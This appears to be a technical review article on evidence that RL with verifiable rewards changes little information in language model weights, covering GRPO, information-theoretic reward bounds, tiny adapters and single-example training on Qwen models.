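# Evidence that reinforcement learning on language models changes little information in the weights

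## What reinforcement learning does to a language model, and what "little information" can mean

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the right ones more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used RLVR to raise a model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

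Other experiments suggest that gains of this sort add very little information to the model. Training on one problem is sometimes enough, random rewards help some models, and a few bytes of trained parameters can account for most of an improvement. These experiments measure different things, and a model can change a lot by one measure and hardly at all by another.

### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

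A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. To write an answer, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the function again. A "7B" model has about seven billion weights, which take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

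In pretraining, an optimiser starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts all of them so that the model puts more probability on the token that actually comes next in a huge body of text. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) lists the stages for Olmo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI with public weights and training data. Olmo trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, and then on 100 billion more from a mix aimed at mathematics, code and reasoning. Researchers call this smaller, more selective second stage mid-training. The result is a base model, which continues text. Its training data included many worked solutions, but it has not yet been trained to answer a user.

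Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) carries on with next-token prediction, now on example answers. For a problem x, an example answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and weights θ, training lowers the sum

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

which is large when the model finds the example's tokens improbable. Every token counts equally, so the pressure towards the example's phrasing is as strong as the pressure towards its reasoning. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, suspect that this is why SFT has to write so much into the weights: nothing in the data separates the useful features of an answer from the incidental ones.

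### One step of RLVR

RLVR needs a checker but no example answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), which gave the method its name, describes a checker that extracts the final answer from the model's text, compares it with the known answer, and gives a reward of 10 if they match and 0 otherwise.

Most of the evidence on how much RLVR changes comes from mathematics, which suits such a checker. Three benchmarks recur. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. MATH-500 is a random sample of 500 test problems, drawn for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) from the 12,500 high-school competition problems in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). Each AIME exam has only fifteen questions, so one more correct answer raises a score by several percentage points. Nearly all the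 models studied are open ones, chiefly Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Olmo, because outsiders can subtract the old weights from the new only when they can download both. How well the same measurements carry over to companies' unreleased models is mostly unknown.

One example is an AIME 2025 problem used in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026): how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0? The answer is 117. The model writes eight complete answers, or rollouts, which differ because the sampling is random. If two of them end in 117, the checker gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. It checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof.

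The weights should now move so that the average reward goes up. Write y for a whole rollout, r(x, y) for its reward and J(θ) for the average reward under the current weights. The direction of steepest increase is the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log p(y | x; θ) ]

The term ∇ log p(y | x; θ) is a vector with one entry per weight, and it points in the direction that makes rollout y more probable. The average scales each rollout's vector by its reward. J sums p(y | x; θ) · r(x, y) over every possible answer. Only p depends on the weights, and ∇p equals p · ∇ log p, so the gradient of J is an average over the model's own samples. A handful of rollouts can estimate that average without differentiating the checker.

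Estimates from a handful of rollouts are noisy. The usual remedy, which *Sparsity Curse* (2026) sets beside the plain formula, replaces r(x, y) with r(x, y) − b(x), where the baseline b(x) is a guess at the reward the model typically earns on that problem. Because probabilities sum to one, ∇ log p averages to zero, and the subtraction leaves the expected gradient alone while cutting the noise. Older recipes trained a second network, about as large as the model, to supply the guess. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) did away with that network. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes the baseline from the other rollouts on the same problem. With eight rewards r₁ to r₈, the advantage of rollout i is

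Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₈)) / std(r₁, …, r₈)

With two successes in eight the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Other splits give other values:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
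| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none present |

GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it, whether or not that token helped. The optimiser then moves the weights a small way along the combined gradient, with a clipping rule that limits the step, and the updated model generates the next batch of rollouts. In the run that started directly from its base model, DeepSeek used 16 rollouts on each of 32 problems per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts.

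In the top and bottom rows of the table, all eight rollouts earn the same reward, so every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group adds nothing to the gradient. Many recipes also include a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which can still move the weights a little. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition problems, where 70% of the steps showed zero reward and zero loss. Verma nearly stopped the run because it seemed broken, but the model was learning steadily from the steps that had groups with mixed rewards.

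So under a right-or-wrong check, a model learns only from problems that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Clay and colleagues tested what happens when right answers are rare by rewarding models for producing one particular film quotation. A Qwen model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. A smaller one that started near 0.5% never did. They say that partial credit for near misses removes this limit, but most RLVR gives no partial credit.

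*DeepSeekMath* also compares SFT with GRPO, and the comparison explains why one would expect RLVR to add little information to a model. Both methods follow a gradient that is a sum of ∇ log p terms, each multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT, the text comes from outside the model and every coefficient is 1. In GRPO, the model generates the text itself, and only the problems and the coefficients come from outside.

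### Five quantities that can be small

"Little information" could refer to any of the following.

- The bits that the reward supplies. Experiments probe this by cutting the training set to a single problem or by swapping the checker for a coin toss. A right-or-wrong check yields at most one bit per rollout, as Morris and colleagues note.
- The number of parameters sufficient to hold the update. Researchers freeze the original weights, train a small add-on called an adapter, and shrink it until scores suffer. Morris and colleagues brought a 7B Qwen model to 91% on GSM8K with 13 trained numbers, or 26 bytes.
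- The number of stored weights that change. Here the experiment compares the model's file before and after training, entry by entry. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that 5% to 30% of the weights differed.
- The distance and direction in which the weights move. Researchers treat all the weights as one long vector and subtract the old from the new. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured RLVR runs from the Olmo 3 7B base model that moved it by 0.06% to 0.15% of its length, while SFT stages moved their models by 15% to 16%.
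- The change in behaviour. These experiments compare what the two models write. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports one in which a base model answered MATH-500 and the researchers substituted the trained model's choice of token at a few points of disagreement. Accuracy went from 71.1% to 85.3%; the trained model itself scored 84.4%.

None of these places a simple bound on the others. A one-bit reward can slightly change every weight in the model, because it multiplies a gradient with billions of entries.

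The number of changed weights also doesn't determine how large an adapter must be. In a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, changing only the diagonal alters 4,096 of nearly 17 million entries, but no low-rank adapter can reproduce the change, because each row moves in its own direction. (The rank of a matrix is its number of independent directions, and adapters save space by keeping it low.) Adding 0.01 to every entry changes all of them, yet one number describes the update. Mukherjee and colleagues found updates closer to the diagonal case. These were sparse, scattered through almost every matrix, and of nearly full rank. In the work of Morris and colleagues, by contrast, fixed random matrices spread 13 numbers over whole weight matrices. These findings are compatible because many different updates reach the same score. The adapter result shows that a tiny one exists, but not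 whether ordinary training finds it.

A change to a small fraction of the weights can still take a lot of information to describe. If a tenth of seven billion weights change, just listing which ones takes about 3.3 billion bits, or 400 megabytes, unless the positions follow some pattern. Rounding also makes the count of changed weights less reliable. The usual 16-bit format keeps about three significant digits, so a small update to a weight can disappear when the computer stores it.

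The distance a model's weights move is a poor guide to how much its output changes. Shiromani defines the leverage of an update as the shift it causes in next-token probabilities, relative to the shift from random weight changes of the same size. Two long stretches of pretraining moved Olmo 3's weight vector by more than a third of its length and had leverage just under 1, no better than random. The RLVR runs had leverage between 388 and 1,508. Because leverage is relative to the size of the update, a small update with high leverage can still change the output less in total than a large one with low leverage. Even so, these results rule out concluding that a model barely changed just because its weights barely moved.

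Behaviour can change even when the weights stay the same. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), the Olmo 3 7B base model scored 77.3% on MATH-500 when its answers had to begin with a well-chosen two-token opening, and between 33% and 47% when they had to begin with a paragraph break and then a random token.

### The shortest message that would do the job

Suppose a receiver already has the old model. We can define the information in an update as the length of the shortest message that would let the receiver turn the old model into a model as good as the new one. This definition is useful because it does not depend on how the update is stored.

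Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give this idea a precise form. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

where P is any program that may use the weights, and its length is in bits. The program might contain a prompt, an adapter, or some compressed training examples with instructions to fine-tune on them, which puts very different kinds of evidence on one scale. General software libraries come free. No procedure can compute the minimum, so every figure is an upper bound: a working program of a certain length proves that the task needs no more than that.

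The bounds can be very low. Three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without help, and a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Raising it further to 78.4% took a program of around 150 kilobytes, and far longer programs added little. The amount of information needed therefore depends heavily on the target score, and "as good as the new model" is only meaningful for a specified task. Reproducing all of the new model's habits would take a longer message.

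The definition also shows why the size of a weight change can be a misleading measure of the information it contains. A fine-tuning update compressed to one bit per weight still takes three billion bits for a model with three billion weights. The whole GSM8K training set that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used takes about 30 million bits, so sending the data and a training script takes about a hundredth as many bits as sending the compressed update. In principle, the same method works for RLVR. The sender transmits the problems, their answers, the script and a random seed, and the receiver repeats the run. The information in the update cannot exceed the length of that package, however many weights changed.

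This bound shows a limit of the definition, which ignores computation. To unpack such a message for DeepSeek's run, the receiver would have to generate those 5.3 million rollouts again. Similarly, the rules of chess fit on a page, but getting from them to strong play takes an enormous amount of work. A short message is therefore possible both when the base model could already do the task and needed a cue, and when long training built an ability that a compact recipe happens to specify.

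## How many bits the reward can supply

During an RLVR run, the checker's marks are the only new evidence about which answers are right. Each mark is either "right" or "wrong", so it supplies at most one bit of information, which limits how much a run can learn from the marks.

### The ceiling for one problem

Seeing an event of probability p supplies log₂(1/p) bits, so a rare event is more informative than a common one. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, a "right" supplies 0.15 bits and a "wrong" 3.3 bits. The average, weighted by how often each mark comes up, is the entropy:

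H(p) = p · log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1/(1 − p))

A group of k rollouts on the same problem therefore carries at most k · H(p) bits. Morris and colleagues use this figure when they compare RLVR with SFT.

| Success rate | Bits per rollout, at most | Bits per eight rollouts, at most | Groups of eight with identical marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.4 | 96% |
| 3.5% | 0.22 | 1.8 | 75% |
| 25% | 0.81 | 6.5 | 10% |
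| 50% | 1.00 | 8.0 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 3.8 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.6 | 92% |

GRPO gets no information from a group in which every answer receives the same reward, so at very low and very high success rates it loses much of the little information available. The top two rows match the starting success rates of the two models in the film-quotation test by Clay and colleagues. With groups of eight, the model that learned the quotation would have at least one success in one group out of four, and the model that never learned it would have one in one group out of twenty-five.

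Multiplying by k usually overstates the total, because rollouts that end in the same answer get the same mark. If eight rollouts on a problem end in four different numbers, either one of the four is right or none is, so there are five possible outcomes and the marks supply at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes just under 10 bits to write down, so the checker can't supply more than 10 bits on one AIME problem, however many rollouts it marks.

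### Counts for whole runs

The best-known count comes from *LoRA Without Regret*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025 with John Schulman as lead author. One of its experiments trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 competition problems, with 32 rollouts for each. At one bit per rollout, the checker supplied at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The model's weights take up about 128 billion bits.

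DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, using 5.3 million rollouts. By the same arithmetic, the rewards supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte.

Both totals assume that every rollout supplies a full bit, which would require a 50% success rate on every problem throughout training. An average of 50% is not enough, because a model that always solves half of its problems and never solves the rest has that average but gets no information from the checker. The cap from the answers can also be lower than the number of rollouts. If all 10,000 problems had three-digit answers, 32 rollouts on each could reveal at most 100,000 bits in total, rather than 320,000.

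### The proof and its assumptions

One might suspect that a long rollout smuggles more information into the weights than its mark contains, since the gradient has billions of entries. Thinking Machines Lab gives a short proof that it does not. Call the unknown reward function R, and write I(G; R) for the mutual information between the update G and R: the number of bits that G reveals about R. For one rollout, G is the product of S, the gradient of the rollout's log-probability, and the advantage, Adv. Given everything that has happened so far in training,

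I(G; R) ≤ I(S, Adv; R) = I(Adv; R | S) ≤ H(Adv)

The first step holds because G is computed from S and Adv, and computation cannot add information about R to its inputs. The second holds because the model generated the rollout before the checker scored it, so S alone gives no new information about R. The last holds because a quantity cannot provide more information than its entropy. If the advantage can take B distinguishable values, the limit is log₂ B bits, regardless of the model's size.

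Yingru Li's 2025 article *Information Bandwidth in Reinforcement Learning* arrives at a similar limit and also considers a richer kind of update. According to Lu (2025), in *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?*, Li starts from the case in which one advantage A multiplies the gradient of the whole rollout:

g = ∇ log π(a | s) · A

Here π is the model's probability for the text a, given the prompt s. This update carries at most log₂ B bits. If each step t has its own advantage, the update becomes

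g = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Aₜ

and the limit rises to H(r), the entropy of the rewards. With a separate pass-or-fail mark on each of 500 steps, that could be as much as 500 bits. With only a final mark it is still at most one bit, so spreading a single reward over the tokens in a cleverer way adds no information about correctness.

Lu describes B as the batch size, while in the proof above it is the number of values that the advantage can take. The two are linked in GRPO, where a group of eight right-or-wrong rollouts can produce only 15 different advantages, and log₂ 15 is 3.9 bits. But each advantage depends on the whole group's average, so most of those 3.9 bits describe the other seven rollouts, and adding up 3.9 bits for each rollout would count the same results several times. The group carries at most eight bits, one per rollout.

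The proof requires that the model learn nothing about the checker while it writes. A coding agent that runs the tests as it works and reads the error messages breaks this condition, because its text then contains information about what the tests check. The limit also applies only to policy-gradient methods with one reward per rollout. Thinking Machines Lab points out that other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract much more information from each episode, for instance by training the model to predict what it will observe. Most of the mathematics experiments behind the "little information" claim meet these conditions.

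### How supervised fine-tuning compares

SFT has a target for every token. A target token to which the model gave probability q supplies log₂(1/q) bits, and Thinking Machines Lab puts the average for typical language-model data at around one bit per token. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. An example answer of 12,000 tokens would thus supply roughly 12,000 bits under SFT, while an RL rollout of the same length supplies at most one bit.

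Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate that the GSM8K training set takes about 30 million bits to transmit. Morris and colleagues ran GRPO on the same 7,500 problems for three passes, with four rollouts per problem in each pass. Those 90,000 rollouts supply at most 90,000 bits of reward, less than 1/300 of what the training set takes.

These ratios exaggerate how much more SFT teaches about correctness, because most of the bits in an example answer describe its wording. Suppose that the examples are the model's own correct answers, as Morris and colleagues assume for simplicity. If the model succeeds a quarter of the time, learning that an answer is correct provides log₂ 4, or 2 bits, even if the answer takes thousands of bits to spell out. Finding a correct answer by sampling takes four rollouts on average, so the yield is half a bit per rollout. SFT has a real advantage when somebody else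 supplies an answer that the model would almost never have written. At a success rate of one in a million, such an answer provides about 20 bits, and sampling would take about a million rollouts to find it.

The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tests an extreme case in which a learner must memorise a random number between 1 and N. In supervised learning, the learner sees the number, which provides log₂ N bits, so one episode should be enough. A learner told only "right" or "wrong" should need a number of episodes proportional to N, and the post's 60 training runs agreed with the prediction. With N = 1,024, the label provides 10 bits, while the feedback on a first guess provides about 0.01. Prior knowledge can't help a learner guess a random number, though, and language models start RLVR after pretraining on trillions of tokens.

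### What the ceiling leaves open

The ceiling of 320,000 bits limits what training can learn from the checker, but it doesn't cover the other influences on the update. The gradient S also depends on the text the model sampled, the weights it already had, and the choice of problems. A training set made up entirely of competition mathematics, for example, draws on some of the model's habits and not others. If a coin toss replaced the checker, the rewards would carry no information about correctness, but they would still produce nonzero advantages, which would change the weights.

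Morris and colleagues treat the sampled text as noise, arguing that without the rewards it holds no useful signal for improving at the task. That is right if "useful signal" means evidence about which answers are correct. But the text could still affect accuracy, because a model that already favours good methods might improve just by using them more often, and some models do improve under random rewards.

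The ceiling also doesn't limit how much behaviour changes. Suppose a model solves half of its problems by writing out the algebra and half by guessing from a pattern, and only the algebra works reliably. A few dozen marks are enough to tell which method is better. Once the model always uses the algebra, half of its answers look very different, although the marks only had to provide enough information to choose between two methods it already had.

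The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) discusses why reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, while ten steps of pretraining achieve practically nothing. At DeepSeek's batch size of 512 rollouts, ten steps of RL supply at most 5,120 bits. The essay's explanation, which it labels speculative, is that these bits all concern success at the task, whereas next-token prediction spreads its far larger supply over every detail of the text. The essay cites as evidence that SFT on a model's own successful rollouts usually works less well than policy gradients, even though SFT has a target at every token and should win easily if the number of bits decided the outcome.

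A few thousand bits could also be enough for a large gain. Vergara-Browne and colleagues raised Olmo 3 32B's GSM8K score with a program of only 4,358 bits, so 5,120 bits need not be too few. But they searched for a short program rather than using gradient descent, so their result doesn't show that ten steps of RLVR would find an equivalent. The essay accepts that the reward supplies too few bits for larger changes, such as teaching a model a language from scratch, and that mid-training has to bring the model close enough first.

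### From few bits in to few bits stored

Thinking Machines Lab uses the count to explain why small adapters are enough for RLVR, including the rank-1 adapters in its own experiments. Earlier research on synthetic facts found that networks can store about two bits per parameter. At that rate, a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, with about three million parameters, should hold about six million bits, nearly twenty times the 320,000 that the checker could supply.

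This division alone does not show how much an adapter must store, partly because it assumes that the adapter needs to store only what the checker taught. In ordinary training, each update also contains noise from the particular text the model sampled. Morris and colleagues expect this noise to cancel over many rollouts while the useful part accumulates, which is reasonable, but some noise will remain after any finite run. The count therefore suggests that a small update could store what the checker taught, not that full training produces such an update.

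Spare capacity in an adapter doesn't guarantee that the optimiser will find good values for its weights. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, although both had more than enough capacity to store the bits the reward supplied. Two bits per parameter is also a maximum for very long training, so it is a poor guide to how quickly a network learns.

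*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a Stanford student project by Gernitis, tested the prediction that, if capacity is the constraint, rewards that carry more information require larger adapters. The experiments used a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights. One set of runs rewarded the final answer, another rewarded each reasoning step, and a third rewarded every token according to a larger model's probabilities. Rank-1 adapters matched full training in all three, within the noise of a 100-problem test, and Gernitis concludes that the prediction is false.

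The experiment was probably too small to settle that. Each run had 100 steps of 16 rollouts, with at most 1,536 tokens per rollout, so the per-token reward covered no more than 2.5 million tokens. Gernitis puts a rank-1 adapter at 0.01% to 0.1% of the model's parameters, which at two bits each is between 0.3 and 3.4 million bits. The per-token reward may therefore never have supplied more information than the rank-1 adapter could hold, particularly if many of the token rewards were predictable from one another. That reward also raised accuracy by only about five percentage points, so differences between ranks would be hard to detect.

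The limit on how many bits the reward can supply can also be far above what a task needs. In Morris and colleagues' GSM8K runs, the reward could supply up to 90,000 bits, but 13 trained parameters, or 208 bits, were enough to hold most of the improvement. Either the rewards were largely redundant or most of the information in them didn't affect the score.

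## Training on a single example

If most of the reward information in a run is redundant, training on far fewer problems should work almost as well. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) cut the training set to one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model with 1.5 billion weights that Alibaba specialised for mathematics. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached after training on 1,209 problems.

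### The problem and the run

The 1,209 problems were a random sample from DeepScaleR, a public collection of about 40,000 competition problems with answers. To choose one, the researchers trained the model on the whole sample for 500 steps and recorded its success rate on each problem in each pass. They then ranked the problems by how much that rate varied across passes.

The top-ranked problem concerns the pressure of wind on a sail, P = kAV³, where A is the sail's area and V is the wind's velocity. A wind of 8 miles per hour puts 4 pounds on 2 square feet, and the task is to find the velocity that puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The first case gives k = 1/256, so in the second V³ = 2048 and V is about 12.7. The answer key has 12.8, which is slightly wrong. The untrained model usually got the algebra right, and its answers varied only in the cube root. Of 128 sampled answers, 57.8% ended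 in 12.7 and 6.3% in 12.8, so at first the checker rejected most of the good answers.

Each training step used 128 copies of the problem with eight rollouts per copy, or 1,024 rollouts in total, so a full run of 2,000 steps produced about two million. The researchers saved the model every 20 steps and reported results for the saved copy with the highest average score on six benchmarks. These were MATH-500, two years of AIME, AMC 2023 (40 somewhat easier contest problems), Minerva Math (272 university science problems) and OlympiadBench (675 olympiad-level problems).

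| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Minerva | Olympiad | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 6.7 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 22.2 | 4.6 | 17.6 |
| Sail problem only | 72.8 | 15.4 | 51.6 | 29.8 | 33.5 | 7.1 | 35.0 |
| 1,209 problems | 73.6 | 17.1 | 50.6 | 32.4 | 33.6 | 8.3 | 35.9 |
| 1,209 problems, any readable answer rewarded | 65.0 | 8.3 | 45.9 | 17.6 | 29.9 | 5.4 | 28.7 |

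The 73.6% comes from training on a different single problem, about a circle and a line, which ranked thirteenth and brought the average to 35.7%. Training on both problems gave 74.8% on MATH-500 and an average of 36.6%. Picking the best saved copy by its test scores slightly inflates the results for both the large and small training sets. With 500 test questions, the sampling error is about two points, so MATH-500 can't distinguish the results of training on one problem from those of training on 1,209.

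### How much information one problem supplies

The answer key, "12.8", has four characters, each a digit or a decimal point, so it holds at most 4 · log₂ 11, or about 14 bits. The model already gave that answer once in 16 samples, so learning that it is the rewarded answer supplies only log₂ 16, or 4 bits. As with AIME answers, more rollouts can't increase this amount.

The checker's marks are still useful after the model has learned the problem's answer, because each mark applies to a newly written solution. The update makes the features that successful solutions share more likely, such as correct algebra, a completed calculation, and a result placed where the checker looks for it. At a 6.3% success rate, about four groups in ten contain at least one success, so GRPO has a training signal from the first step. By the end, the checker had marked about six times as many rollouts as in the Thinking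 Machines Lab run on 10,000 problems. Using one example therefore limits the variety of problems but not the amount of feedback. Wang and colleagues note that their method saves no computation and may need more than usual.

The sail problem and its answer take up about 300 bytes, and the settings and random seed add little. If the hardware reproduces the arithmetic exactly, rerunning the training from these would produce the same weight update, so the update can't contain much more than a few hundred bytes of information. Selecting the problem from 1,209 candidates adds only about 10 bits, although finding it took a lot of work, including a training run with all 1,209 answers.

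Choosing the example carefully was only partly necessary. The researchers trained on 14 problems one at a time, including some from the middle and bottom of the ranking, and compared each run's best MATH-500 score with the 65.6% they got from rewarding any readable answer. Six runs beat that score by at least five points, including two that used problems from near the bottom. Another six scored within two points of it. The remaining two scored 54.0% and 45.0%; one used a problem with a wrong answer key, and the other used a problem so hard that the model almost never solved it.

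### Improvement after the problem is solved

The model solved its training problem almost every time before step 100, but its test scores kept rising. With the sail problem, its average score on the six benchmarks rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the circle problem, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization.

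The researchers attribute the continued improvement to the model's occasional mistakes, since a group of eight correct rollouts contributes nothing to the GRPO gradient. The training loss includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more possible next tokens and keeps its success rate slightly below 100%. At 99%, about ten of the 128 groups in each step would still contain a wrong answer, and GRPO penalises a lone wrong answer heavily. The researchers confirmed that the policy gradient stayed above zero after step 100. Without the bonus, test scores improved little after about step 150. Adding it raised the average score by 2.3 points, and more random sampling during training added another 0.8.

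It is less clear why practising on a solved problem helps with other problems. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the bonus makes the model try new ways of writing a solution, while training on the known problem penalises those that make the calculation wrong. They did not test this conjecture.

After about 1,400 training steps, the model's answers to the sail problem began to mix the correct algebra with fragments of code and words from several languages. The checker kept rewarding them because the final answers were still right. At step 1,860, the model still wrote normal solutions to MATH-500 problems and got 74% of them right.

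Training on the circle problem, which is a geometry problem, also raised accuracy in other subjects, from 37.1% to 89.5% in algebra and from 24.2% to 83.9% in number theory. Much of that gain comes from answering in a readable form, which helps in every subject. But training on the circle problem still beat training with the format-only reward in all seven MATH-500 subjects, by 3 to 13 points. It also raised accuracy on the easier part of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on the 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%.

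Self-checking also became more common. The researchers counted the words "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" in the model's test answers, and the count rose mainly after step 1,250. It stayed below 100 across benchmarks with more than 1,500 questions, and the base model already used such words. In the run on 1,209 problems, the count drifted down but the scores were just as good, so these words probably didn't cause the improvement.

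### Which part of the loss does the work

Late improvement on test problems resembles grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training data and much later begins to generalise. Grokking depends heavily on weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step. Wang and colleagues therefore trained on the sail problem with different loss terms enabled, and recorded the best score on each benchmark separately.

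| Terms in the loss | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| Weight decay and drift penalty | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Policy gradient | 71.8 | 15.4 |
| Policy gradient and weight decay | 71.4 | 16.3 |
| Policy gradient, weight decay and drift penalty | 70.8 | 15.0 |
| All of these and the entropy bonus | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| Policy gradient and entropy bonus | 75.6 | 17.1 |
| Entropy bonus | 63.4 | 8.8 |

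Weight decay makes no visible difference, which rules out the usual account of grokking as an explanation for the gain. The policy gradient alone produces most of the gain, and the entropy bonus adds a few points. Surprisingly, the bonus alone, with no reward, raises MATH-500 accuracy to 63.4%.

Changing the answer key gives a cleaner test of whether correctness matters. With the more accurate key, 12.7, the model reached 73.4%, about the same as with 12.8. With 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives and can learn to give every time, it reached only 57.0%. With a six-digit number that the model never guesses, it reached 64.4%. Every rollout in that last run failed, so the policy gradient vanished and left mainly the entropy bonus, which explains why the score is so close to that of the bonus alone. Rewarding a right answer raised the score about 17 points more than rewarding a guessable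 wrong one. But rewarding "4" still left the model 21 points above where it started, so a large part of the gain can't come from learning to solve problems correctly.

### How much of the gain is answer format

The benchmark's grading program looks for a final answer inside a LaTeX box. Before training, only 60% of the model's MATH-500 answers contained one. Wang and colleagues ran a control that gave a reward of 1 for any answer the program could read, right or wrong, and this raised the MATH-500 score to 65.0%. The conference version of their paper therefore reports gains beyond format correction of 8.6 points on MATH-500 and 7.0 on the six-benchmark average. Format accounts for the other 29 of the 37.6 points gained on MATH-500, or 77%, and for 61% of the rise in the average. The gains from the run on 1,209 problems divide in nearly the same way, so this weakness applies to RLVR on this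 model in general, not just to single-example training.

"Format" is a slightly misleading name for what the control teaches, because a reward for readable answers would also teach the model to finish them. The researchers had QwQ-32B, a larger Alibaba model, judge whether each of the untrained model's answers contained the correct result anywhere, boxed or not. The score was 35.8%, against 36.0% from the grading program, so few correct results were missed for lack of a box. But in about 40% of its MATH-500 answers, the untrained model fell into repeating itself at the end, and such an answer may never reach a result.

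Boxing can't explain the late improvement. Between steps 60 and 1,860, the share of answers with a box fell from 97.4% to 94.2%, while accuracy rose from 69.8% to 74.0%. The choice of problem also matters. When the researchers trained on only the hard step of the sail problem, "Calculate ∛2048", the average reached 30.0%, compared with 28.7% for the format control and 35.0% for the full problem. They suggest that the full problem leaves more room for different lines of reasoning.

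A low baseline score inflates the measured gain from training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, cite Oertell and colleagues' argument that evaluation artifacts contributed to the gains others had reported from random rewards. The same concern applies to single-example training, and some of the evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' own results. Their training software saves weights at 32 bits, while the downloaded model uses 16. Saving the untrained model at 32 bits raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 39.6%, so using the 32-bit model as the baseline would reduce the reported gain by 3.6 percentage points.

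The prompt makes a much larger difference. Putting the sail problem and a model-written solution before each test question raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 75.4% without changing any weights. RLVR on the same problem raised it to 79.2%. Across the six benchmarks, the prompt raised the score by 15.0 points, compared with 17.8 for training. The prompt was less effective on the 1.5B model, which reached 59.0% on MATH-500. Four standard example problems from Qwen's evaluation code helped the 7B model far less than the sail problem did, so a baseline with a conventional prompt would have missed most of the gain.

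### Models that gain less

The near-tie between one problem and 1,209 holds for few of the models that Wang and colleagues tested. These are averages over the six benchmarks:

| Model | Before | Sail problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | 38.2 |
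| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9 | 46.3 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |

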